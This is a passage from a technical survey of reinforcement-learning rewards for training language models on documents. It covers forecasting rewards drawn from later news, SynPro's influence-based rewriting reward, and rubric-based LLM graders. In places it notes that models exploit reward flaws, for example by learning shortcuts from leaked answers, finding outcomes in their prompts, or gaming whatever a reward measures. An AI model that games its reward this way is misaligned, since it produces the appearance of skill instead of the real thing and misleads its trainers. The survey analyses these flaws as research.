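The models could plausibly have made these benchmark gains without learning new facts. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to tell whether the product of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, is positive. A quarter of the training examples worked through the product step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the step-by-step method but usually gave only an answer, which was no better than a guess. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% within a small number of training steps.

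This happens so fast because long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time. If 25% of responses are long, they make up 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, of the correct ones. A model that learns to reproduce the correct responses will write long ones 40% of the time after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three. The reward mainly makes an existing but rare way of answering more common.

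Something similar may happen when a reward for predicting text leads a model to reason at length. RLP's results depend heavily on how long the thoughts can be. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 42.2. With a limit of 512 it averaged 24.7, below the 34.0 it scored without further training, and with a limit of 64 it averaged 11.5. The text and the reward formula were the same each time, so much of the effect seems to come from the model learning to write long or short responses.

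A direct test would train copies of a model on the same new passages, one copy with each method and one with next-token prediction, and then test them all on the kind of questions SEAL uses. A copy trained with both RLP and next-token prediction would also be worth including, since next-token prediction could teach it the facts and RLP's reward could teach it to reason with them.

In RPT, RLPT and RLP, the opening of a document serves as the question and its continuation as the reference answer. RPT checks the prediction by exact match, RLPT uses a grader, and RLP measures the probability of the true token. In many of the experiments, human-written solutions and question-answer data make up all or part of the corpus. RLPT also needs instruction data to get started, and RPT started from a model that had already learned to reason.

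## Using later news as the answer

A model can't have read a news story published after its training data ends. If someone writes a question about an event in that later period, a news story reporting it can supply the reference answer.

Trainers rarely wait for events to happen, because they can ask about past events that came after the model's training data ends. For example, they can ask a model whose data ends in June 2024 to forecast the November 2024 election, then compute the reward immediately because the result is already known. A trainer can write thousands of such questions from old news.

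### Scoring a probability

A sensible forecast can turn out wrong, so the model gives a probability instead of a plain yes or no. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the squared error averaged over questions. For one question it is

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of the score. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

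The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its honest probability. Suppose that the evidence supports a 70% chance:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is uncertainty that no forecast can remove, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Rewarding accuracy alone wouldn't encourage the model to forecast the true chance, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 would get the same reward.

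The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. But a forecast of 0.001 for an event that happens gets a log score of −6.9, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports more stable training with the Brier score, perhaps for this reason. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes more generally that proper rules agree on the best forecast but can give different learning signals before the model reaches it.

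GRPO can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule when it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and two rollouts forecast 0.85 and 0.95. The higher forecast scores 0.02 better if the event happens and 0.18 worse if it doesn't. The higher forecast does worse on average, since 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.18 = −0.02, so training moves the model down towards 0.8. After dividing by the standard deviation, the better-scoring forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether or not the event happens. The higher forecast then gets +1 80% of the time, so training moves the model towards certainty.

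Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw this in a 14-billion-weight model trained on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division reduced that share to 7.9%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse and left accuracy about the same.

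### Turning articles into questions

The best-documented system is OpenForecaster, which Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained from Qwen3-8B. They started with 248,321 articles from Forbes, CNN and three other outlets, published between June 2023 and April 2025. Each article went through these steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes up to three questions, each with some background, a date by which the event is settled, and a short answer copied from the article.
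2. Llama-4-Maverick, another model, rejects questions that don't look ahead or that the article doesn't clearly settle. It keeps the best of the rest.
3. The same model rewrites any wording that gives the answer away, and a program discards questions that still contain the answer.

One of the published examples asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The filters removed 93% of the questions:

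| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| Valid questions | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After filtering by type of answer | 62,279 |
| Settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Generating the training set cost about $2,200, or four cents for each question kept. Qwen3-32B answered 95% of the questions correctly when given the source article, so most of the reference answers follow from the articles.

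The questions had to be filtered, because training on 30,000 unfiltered ones made Qwen3-8B a worse forecaster. Before the rewriting step, more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, attributes the decline to shortcuts the model learns from unfiltered questions.

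During training, the model sees a question and up to five excerpts from news published at least a month before the settlement date. It gives a short answer and the probability q that this answer is right. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, checks whether the answer matches the reference, and the reward is

reward = 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right, otherwise −q²

At a confidence of 0.7, the reward is 1.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one. The part in square brackets and the −q² are a version of the Brier score, and the first 1 is a bonus for accuracy. Without the bonus, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported at 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. After training with the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the bonus, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and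 the model answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the honest probability is still the best one to report.

### Forecasts of later events

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from five outlets that they hadn't used in training. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but a little less accurate than the other large models in the comparison.

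In a smaller run, training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions from Forbes articles raised its accuracy on 207 questions from the Guardian from 19.3% to 22.4%, or about six more correct answers. Its score on the Brier part of the reward rose from −0.009 to 0.086. A model that always reports zero confidence scores 0, so the untrained model did slightly worse than that. The training seems to have improved the model's confidence estimates more than its answers. That would also explain why the full OpenForecaster became better calibrated (its stated confidence came closer to its actual success rate) on science and general knowledge questions unrelated to the news.

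Some of the training questions may not have been forecasts, because Qwen3 could already have been trained on reports of the events. Its developers haven't published the date on which its training data ends, and the questions cover events from January 2024 to the model's release in April 2025. Chandak and colleagues say that the model usually treats 2024 as the future, but that doesn't rule out earlier training on some of those reports. The test questions don't have this problem.

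Ye and colleagues reran the recipe on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. They used a Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. The score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX, but both changes are within the margins of error. Models could run their own searches in the test, and the retrained model searched less than the original, which is unsurprising because OpenForecaster's training supplies the excerpts. AlphaBet, which Ye and colleagues trained to search as well as forecast, scored 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.528 on FutureX. It was trained on an earlier part of Forecast-Dojo, so it has an advantage on that benchmark.

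A second experiment gives clearer numbers. In Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, the question comes only from news published before a cutoff date. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which takes no part in the training and never sees the forecasts, then reads later news and decides whether the event happened. Qwen3-32B trained on 5,120 such questions with the log score as its reward. These are Brier scores on events after the training period, for 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus:

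| Model | Generated questions | Metaculus questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.179 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size, and the improvement carried over to questions that people had written. But the untrained model was barely better than answering 0.5 every time, which left a lot of room for easy gains. If only a fifth of the events in a test happen, answering 0.2 every time instead of 0.5 improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. The comparison doesn't include such a constant forecast, so it's unclear how much the model learned beyond how often these events occur.

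Thinking Machines included a constant forecast in its comparison on a Metaculus tournament, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Always answering 18.8% scored 22.3. The untrained gpt-oss-120b scored 38.6, and training on about 10,000 machine-generated questions raised this to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison. The gain was only three points when the model worked without a research report and special forecasting tools. So there is more to learn than the base rate, though good evidence matters a lot.

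In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, people still forecast better than Turtel and colleagues' best model, which scored 0.190 against 0.151 for the market's prices (lower is better). Forecasting bots in general have improved since. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

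### When the outcome leaks

All of this depends on hiding the outcome from the forecaster, which is hard when the forecaster uses a search engine. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 settled Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

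One reason date-limited searches return later information is that publishers edit pages without changing their dates. A Google search about North Korean missile launches before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021, returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

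To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions where the search had found the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. That difference is larger than any training gain in the table above. In training, leaks like these would reward the model for finding the answer in its prompt.

A frozen archive such as the one behind OpenForecaster prevents later edits, but the search can still favour articles that mattered only in hindsight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

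Wrong settlement dates also cause leaks, because newspapers often report events late. When Chandak and colleagues looked up the true dates for their test questions, only 64% of the questions passed the check. They skipped this step for the training set because of the cost, so some training excerpts that were meant to predate the outcome may already have reported it.

### Questions written with hindsight

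Even with a perfect archive, the question itself can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues examined an earlier set of questions that a model had written from news articles. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened, so the safe answer is yes. They estimated that over 90% of the questions were too specific in this way, though they acknowledged that the estimate was subjective. A small classifier from 2021, finetuned on questions from the set and given no news, reached up to 80% accuracy on the four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%.

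OpenForecaster mostly avoids yes-or-no questions, which removes the bias towards yes. But its question writer also has access to the outcome, so a question like "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister?" reveals that someone will be confirmed. Writing the question from earlier news alone, as in *Future-as-Label*, is safer.

Choosing which questions to keep can reveal their answers. If a trainer in 2025 keeps only settled questions, the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. News coverage is also selective. Newspapers report that schools have closed but not that others stayed open, and they stop covering a company soon after it shuts down. *Future-as-Label* discards questions that later coverage doesn't settle with high confidence, so it probably keeps some of this bias.

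Asking questions before anyone knows the answers solves most of these problems. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions, settled them months later, and estimate that about 96% were unambiguous and verifiable. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the idea to training. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and computes the rewards when the events are settled. The drawback is the wait for outcomes, and events that never reach the news are still left out.

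### Texts that nothing later settles

Later news may answer a question about a news story, but most documents are never followed up by later reports. No future event will reveal which stone Ruth Tarrant used for her lighthouse, whether a step in a proof is valid, or what a manual says about replacing a filter. Later news might show whether the parties to a contract went to court, but that depends on their money and tempers as well as on clause 14. A model could forecast a lawsuit well from how often such disputes reach court, without understanding the clause.

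The reward also doesn't test whether the model remembers the news it has read. Repeated training can make the model memorise outcomes, which is a fault in a forecaster. Turtel and colleagues went through their questions only once, in date order, because further passes led to severe overfitting as the model learned what had happened. Once a newer model's training data covers the events, the questions test its memory instead of its judgement, and the trainer has to start again with more recent news.

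In OpenForecaster and *Future-as-Label*, an automated pipeline writes the questions, and the answers come from later news. The model uses earlier news as evidence for its forecast. A small model checks any free-form answer, and a scoring rule then computes the reward from the forecast and the outcome. Larger models write and filter OpenForecaster's questions and determine the outcomes in *Future-as-Label*. OpenForecaster also trains on about 2,000 questions that people wrote for Metaculus.

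## SynPro: rewarding rewritten text by its effect on training

A reward for training data can measure whether training on the data makes the model better at other tasks. The same set of tasks then works for any number of documents, so no document needs its own test.

At the end of their paper on SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that frontier models will have used all public human-written text by 2028, and propose training a dedicated generator of new pretraining data. Yu and Xiong at Carnegie Mellon University built such a generator, SynPro, and presented it in May 2026 in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. SynPro needs no questions about the documents it rewrites.

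### Pretrain, retrain the generators, rewrite

SynPro is meant for training a model when new text has run out. A common rule of thumb is that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million weights. Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the recommended amount, taken from a filtered collection of English web pages called DCLM-Baseline. Developers usually handle such a shortage by repeating the same pages, but the benefit fades after about four passes.

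SynPro adds rewritten versions of the pages. One generator rephrases a page, correcting the grammar and deleting menus and links. The other reformats it as up to eight questions with answers, such as "What is the Skerry Point lighthouse built from? Basalt." The model trains on these questions, as with SEAL's self-qa prompt, and nobody scores it on them. Both generators start as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about a billion weights, and write a first set of rewrites after some initial training. Then the cycle begins:

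1. The model trains on the original pages and the rewrites. After each pass, a program measures its loss on a fixed reference set. Training stops when the loss is no better than the best of the previous two passes.
2. GRPO retrains the generators to write text that suits the model as it now is.
3. The new generators rewrite every page again. The program adds the results to the training data, and pretraining resumes.

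In the experiments, the reference loss stopped improving after three rounds.

### The three rewards

Each rewrite earns

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

The quality score comes from DataMan, a small language model that other researchers trained to rate text on criteria such as coherence and focus. On its own, this score would reward polished prose on any subject, so the faithfulness reward checks the rewrite against its source. A rephrasing gets 1 if it is close enough in meaning to the original, keeps the same layout, and is no more than 1.25 times as long, and 0 otherwise. Reformatted text looks too different from the original for these tests, so a trained judge decides whether the source supports it.

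Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, had already trained a rephraser with rewards for quality and faithfulness. SynPro mainly adds an influence reward, which estimates whether training on a text would help the current model.

The direct way to measure influence is to train the model on the text for one step and see how far its loss on the reference set falls. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, did this to choose web pages for pretraining. With a model of a billion weights, each measurement took about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. SynPro reverses the calculation. It trains a copy of the model on the reference set once, then checks how much better the copy predicts each rewrite:

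influence = loss on the rewrite before the reference update − loss on it afterwards

The two directions agree, approximately, because of how training works. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. For a small step of size η, training on either text lowers the loss on the other by about

η × (gradient for the rewrite · gradient for the reference set)

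The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.01, and the reference gradient is (2, 1):

| Rewrite | Gradient | Dot product | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | +0.03 |
| B | (1, −3) | 2 − 3 = −1 | −0.01 |

Training on rewrite A would lower the reference loss by about 0.03. Training on the reference set would lower the loss on A by the same amount, perhaps from 2.50 to 2.47. Rewrite B would make the model slightly worse at the reference tasks, so its influence is negative.

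All the rewrites share the single reference update, so each one then needs only two forward passes to compute its loss, one through the original model and one through the updated copy. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced this shortcut in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. In one of their vision models, computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as a forward pass and five times the memory.

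SEAL's 750 updates per round took about 12 GPU-hours. One run of SynPro's generator training scores at least 14,400 rewrites (600 steps with a batch size of 24), which would take about 230 GPU-hours at SEAL's rate. For the 1.1-billion-weight model, all of SynPro's generator training took 29 GPU-hours. SEAL's model was several times larger, which explains part of the difference.

The shortcut is less well tested on language. Ko and colleagues found correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between reversed and direct scores when they trained small neural networks on images, using groups of examples with very different amounts of mislabelling. Yu and Xiong derive the shortcut but don't compare the two scores. The derivation also assumes a small step, and SynPro's rewrites had an average influence of about 0.3. That is a large change in loss, given that the whole SynPro method lowered the 1.1-billion-weight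 model's loss on held-out web text by only 0.08 compared with repetition.

### Results at a tenth of the usual data

Yu and Xiong trained models of three sizes from scratch. These are average percentages of correct answers on nine benchmarks of common sense, language and school science:

| Model size | Original text (tokens) | Repetition | RePro | SynPro | Unique text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
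| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | – | 58.6 | 57.8 |

The last column shows models trained on as many tokens as SynPro's, between 48 and 70 billion, but with enough new pages for the whole of training. SynPro nearly matched these models at the smallest size and slightly outperformed them at the other two, with only 2% to 6% as much original text.

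The paper's main measure is effective tokens, the amount of new text that would give the same score in a single pass. For the smallest model, repetition was worth 6.6 billion effective tokens and SynPro 34.1 billion, or 5.2 times as many. The ratio was 3.7 for the middle model and 3.4 for the largest.

These ratios make modest differences in score look large, because the learning curve is nearly flat by this point. Increasing the smallest model's unique text from 48 to 61 billion tokens improved its score by only 0.1 points. SynPro's lead over repetition was 3.5 points for the smallest model and 4.1 for each of the others, so the falling ratio doesn't mean that the benefit shrank. But the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a test of SynPro on a model of frontier size.

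SynPro's win over unique text depends heavily on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on which SynPro led by more than five points. Without that benchmark, unique text leads by 0.4 points for the middle model, and SynPro's lead for the largest shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. Unique text was also better at both sizes on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Training on web pages in question-and-answer form may especially help models answer exam questions.

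SynPro also improved results other than exam scores. The middle model had a lower loss than the repetition and RePro models on three collections of ordinary text, and it predicted the last word of a passage correctly 40.1% of the time, compared with 35.8% after repetition. Yu and Xiong don't give these figures for the model trained on unique text, so it's unclear whether SynPro would match it on these measures.

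Going by the published GPU-hours, SynPro used about six times as much compute for the smallest model as repetition did before it stopped improving, and 1.8 times as much for the middle one. The extra compute would have done little for repetition, which had already plateaued.

### What each part adds

Yu and Xiong removed parts of the system one at a time with the smallest model:

| Version | Average score | Effective tokens (billions) |
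|---|---|---|
| Full SynPro | 50.3 | 34.1 |
| Without the influence reward | 49.1 | 17.8 |
| Without the faithfulness reward | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Without the quality reward | 47.9 | 11.3 |
| Generators with no reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Repetition | 46.8 | 6.6 |

As with SEAL, a good part of the gain needs no reward. Prompting an untrained generator to rephrase and reformat the text scores 1.7 points higher than repeating the original. Rewarding quality and faithfulness adds another 0.6, and the influence reward adds 1.2. Removing the quality reward gives worse results than skipping reinforcement learning, so the influence and faithfulness rewards aren't enough by themselves. Yu and Xiong don't report repeated runs, so differences of half a point could be chance.

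Reformatting and rephrasing help on different benchmarks. Removing reformatting lowers the average on three science benchmarks by 3.8 points, while removing rephrasing lowers the HellaSwag score by 3.5. The influence reward also seems to change what the generators write. The share of questions asking for a specific fact rose from 45.3% with the initial generator to 54.1% with the final one.

### Checking for collapse

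A model that trains on generated text can lose the rare facts and styles of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. SynPro's design gives some protection because the generators work only from the original pages, not from earlier rewrites, and the originals stay in the training data.

Yu and Xiong also compared rewrites with their sources. When they sorted 500 pages into eight groups by meaning, 99.2% of SynPro's rephrasings fell into the same group as the original, compared with 42.2% for the untrained generator. The groups are broad, so a rephrasing could omit details and still fall into the same one. In a test of how predictable the text was, SynPro's rephrasings kept more of the original variety than the untrained generator's did, but still lost some.

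For reformatted pages, the judge accepted 96.1% of SynPro's output and 34.8% of the untrained generator's. The same judge supplied the training reward, so the first figure is probably too high. The second figure is a reason for caution about having a small model write its own tests, since the untrained generator gave wrong or unsupported answers 57% of the time even when given the page.

One published rephrasing shows how an error can go undetected. The source article, on exam nerves, suggests addressing anxiety as a monster and telling it "you need to leave for a while". The trained generator writes "you need to take a break beforehand", which sounds like advice to the student, but the rephrasing still has the right topic, layout and length.

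There is good evidence that SynPro avoided collapse over three rounds, mainly that the models kept improving on ordinary text they hadn't seen. This doesn't establish what would happen over many more rounds.

### One labelled set for every document

The reference set is FLAN, which Wei, Bosma and colleagues assembled from 62 existing datasets for *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). The tasks include translation, sentiment classification and question answering, and the researchers wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset by hand. SynPro uses the loss on FLAN to compute influence and to decide when to end each round of pretraining. FLAN's labels therefore affect the reward for every rewrite, even though none of them is about the page being rewritten.

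A shared set still requires far fewer questions and answers than SEAL, which needs a separate test for every passage. The set may not need to be large. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used 128 FLAN examples to guide the selection of web pages. This improved the average score on 22 tasks by a relative 10% for a 412-million-weight model and 4% for a larger one.

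FLAN contains data from several benchmarks used to evaluate SynPro, including ARC, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Yu and Xiong write that the reference set doesn't overlap with the evaluation, but they don't say whether they removed these datasets entirely or only the test questions. Either way, the influence reward could favour text that prepares a model for the style of question in these benchmarks.

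The paper's finetuning experiment makes it less likely that this explains the whole gain. Training the middle-sized repetition model directly on FLAN raised its average from 51.7 to 52.9, while SynPro averaged 55.8 without that training. After both models were trained on FLAN, SynPro still led by 3.7 points.

SynPro relies on stronger models to judge faithfulness. Qwen3-1.7B, finetuned on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judges reformatted text, and it agreed with held-out labels 95% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B without this finetuning checks the layout of rephrasings. The generator's strength matters less, since the score fell only from 50.3 to 49.8 when Yu and Xiong built the generator from their own 400-million-weight model, finetuned on FLAN.

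A shared reference set has a drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. FLAN contains nothing about Skerry Point, so a rephrasing that leaves out the sandstone could get as high a reward as one that keeps it. SEAL would penalise the omission if one of its questions were about the stone. Yu and Xiong don't test their models closed-book on the web pages, so their results show better general performance but not how much of any particular page the models learned.

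### Plain text as the reference set

The influence formula needs only a loss, which can be computed on any text. Replacing FLAN with held-out web pages would therefore remove the human labels from this reward. Yu and Xiong don't report trying web pages or any other alternative to FLAN.

The closest evidence comes from MATES, which selects existing pages instead of writing new ones. Yu and colleagues mainly selected pages with LAMBADA, a set of book passages in which the model has to predict the last word. The answers come from the books, although human readers helped to choose the passages. On a 410-million-weight model, the average score across nine benchmarks was 45.9% with LAMBADA and 46.0% with FLAN. FLAN gave a higher score on easy science questions (45.1% against 42.2%), while LAMBADA gave higher scores on HellaSwag and yes-or-no reading questions.

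This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only a short final stage of training, and both versions started from a model whose earlier data MATES had already chosen with LAMBADA. Generating text could also be riskier than selecting it, because a generator can learn to exploit whatever the reward measures. With web pages as the reference, the reward would favour text that helps a model predict web pages, and a lower loss is only weak evidence that a model can answer questions. SynPro would probably still work, with smaller gains on exam questions, but testing this would require a run with each reference set.

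SynPro's influence reward uses questions and reference answers from FLAN's labelled datasets, and these are the same for every document. The web pages supply the content of the rewrites, but SynPro doesn't check answers to questions about them. The reward combines a change in loss with a trained quality score and a faithfulness check. For reformatted text, the faithfulness check relies on labels from Gemini.

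## Automatic graders in place of reference answers

Exact matching, multiple choice and Brier scores all require short answers. A proof, a legal opinion or a page of medical advice can be correct in many different wordings, so a grader has to read it. During training, that grader is usually another language model. Some graders compare the response with a reference answer, some apply a rubric, and some use only the question and the response.

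### Marking proofs against a textbook's solutions

Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, built a dataset from 158 mathematics textbooks that print solutions to their exercises. A program separates the exercises from the explanations and hides the solutions, which leaves 5,183 problems, each paired with a book of about 208,000 tokens on average. The researchers trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on 4,557 of the problems and kept the rest for testing. The model has to write a proof, but can first open the book's table of contents, search for keywords and read whole sections.

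GLM-5.2, a stronger model, compares the finished proof with the hidden solution in eight separate reviews:

proof reward = 1 if all eight reviews accept the proof, otherwise −1

Suppose that a single review accepts a flawed proof 30% of the time. If the reviews were independent, all eight would accept it less than once in 10,000 attempts. But a valid proof, which each review accepts 95% of the time, would pass all eight only 66% of the time. However, the reviews all come from one model, so they can all miss the same error.

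A correct proof also earns a bonus if the model consulted the book. Without the bonus, the model learned to ignore the book. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the share of attempts that used the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. The full system also has a frozen copy of the original model assess each lookup, and it gives less credit to pointless ones. These are the percentages of correct proofs, with each model trained and tested in the same way:

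| Access to the book | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 68.5 |
| Relevant sections supplied in advance | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| The model looks things up itself | 51.5 | 79.5 |

Better reading accounts for only part of the 28-point gain in the last row. When Kong and colleagues tested the trained model without the book, it still scored 71.7%, 16 points more than the original model scored without a book. The other 12 points come from the lookups, which lowered the original model's score by 4.2 points but raised the trained model's by 7.8.

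GLM-5.2 apparently graded both the training proofs and the final tests, so a second grader would have been a useful check. On two outside benchmarks with their own graders, the gains were much smaller, at 1.7 and 2.3 points.

This is close to ordinary RLVR, with a grader in place of a rule. The exercises and solutions are human labels already in the books, and the program only has to find them. The method can't use a document without exercises, such as the lighthouse passage.

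### Rubrics made from documents

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, have stronger models write the exercises. They started with about 100 million tokens of web pages and PDFs:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro discards documents that are poorly written or lack context.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels the subject and proposes three kinds of reader, such as a medical professional or a family caregiver.
3. Gemini writes a question for one of those readers, a reference answer, and a rubric whose criteria have positive or negative weights.
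4. Claude checks that the question makes sense without the document, that the answer is faithful to it, and that the rubric covers the main points.

This produced 101,847 questions with about 11 criteria each. During training, Qwen3-32B scores the response from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the reward is

reward = Σ weight × score

For example, the question might be why the builder of the Skerry Point lighthouse avoided the local stone. The rubric could give 10 points for saying that sandstone crumbled in salt air, 4 for naming basalt, and −6 for blaming the cost. A response would then earn 14 points for including both facts, or −2 for naming basalt but blaming the cost.

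Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.7 on seven benchmarks after this training. It averaged 47.4 after ordinary next-token prediction on the same documents, and 49.7 after finetuning on the reference answers. Li and colleagues also kept the questions and changed what the grader used. The last column below leaves out IFEval, a test of following instructions about things like format and length:

| What the grader uses | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven | Average without IFEval |
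|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| The reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| A rubric for each question | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

The question-specific rubrics lead overall only because of their IFEval score. On the other six benchmarks the four rewards are within a point of each other, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the specific rubrics did worst. The documents may therefore matter more as a source of questions than of rubrics.

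A question is also useless for training if every response gets the same score. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing and revising questions in a loop. For legal questions, one agent extracts the topics, facts and rulings from a court opinion or similar document, and another uses Kimi-K2.6 to write a question and a rubric. A weak model (Qwen3.5-4B) answers five times and a strong one (397 billion weights) three times. Kimi-K2.6 then reviews the scores and either accepts the question or suggests a change. Accepted questions took five rounds on average.

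Simply prompting Kimi for legal questions produced ones that were too hard. The weak model averaged 0.16 and often scored 0 on at least four of its five attempts. The loop raised its average to 0.28 and made the scores more varied, while the strong model's average barely changed. For computer science papers, plain prompting produced questions that were too easy, with the weak model scoring 0.68 and the strong one 0.70. The loop widened this gap, with the weak model scoring 0.46 and the strong one 0.77.

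Kulikov and colleagues then trained one copy of the weak model on 2,800 plain legal questions and another on 2,800 from the loop, with Kimi as the grader. On the legal part of PRBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, GPT-5 gave the weak model 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on the plain questions and 0.441 after training on those from the loop. It gave the untrained strong model 0.404. Kimi's scores were lower but put the four models in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on evaluating with the grader used in training. However, both graders used the same rubrics.

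### Self-grading with a rubric

ARES and Autodata both rely on a stronger model to grade. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) uses other models only to prepare the data. Llama-4-Maverick extracts a research goal and a rubric from a scientific paper, and Claude Sonnet 4 picks the best version. Qwen3-30B-A3B then writes a research plan without seeing the paper or the rubric, and a frozen copy of the same model grades the plan using the rubric. For each rubric item, the grader lists any faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or an overlooked flaw, and gives credit only if it finds none.

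In 225 hours of evaluation, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubrics. This is the only experiment in this section in which people compare responses from before and after training, so it is the best evidence that a model can learn something real from its own grading.

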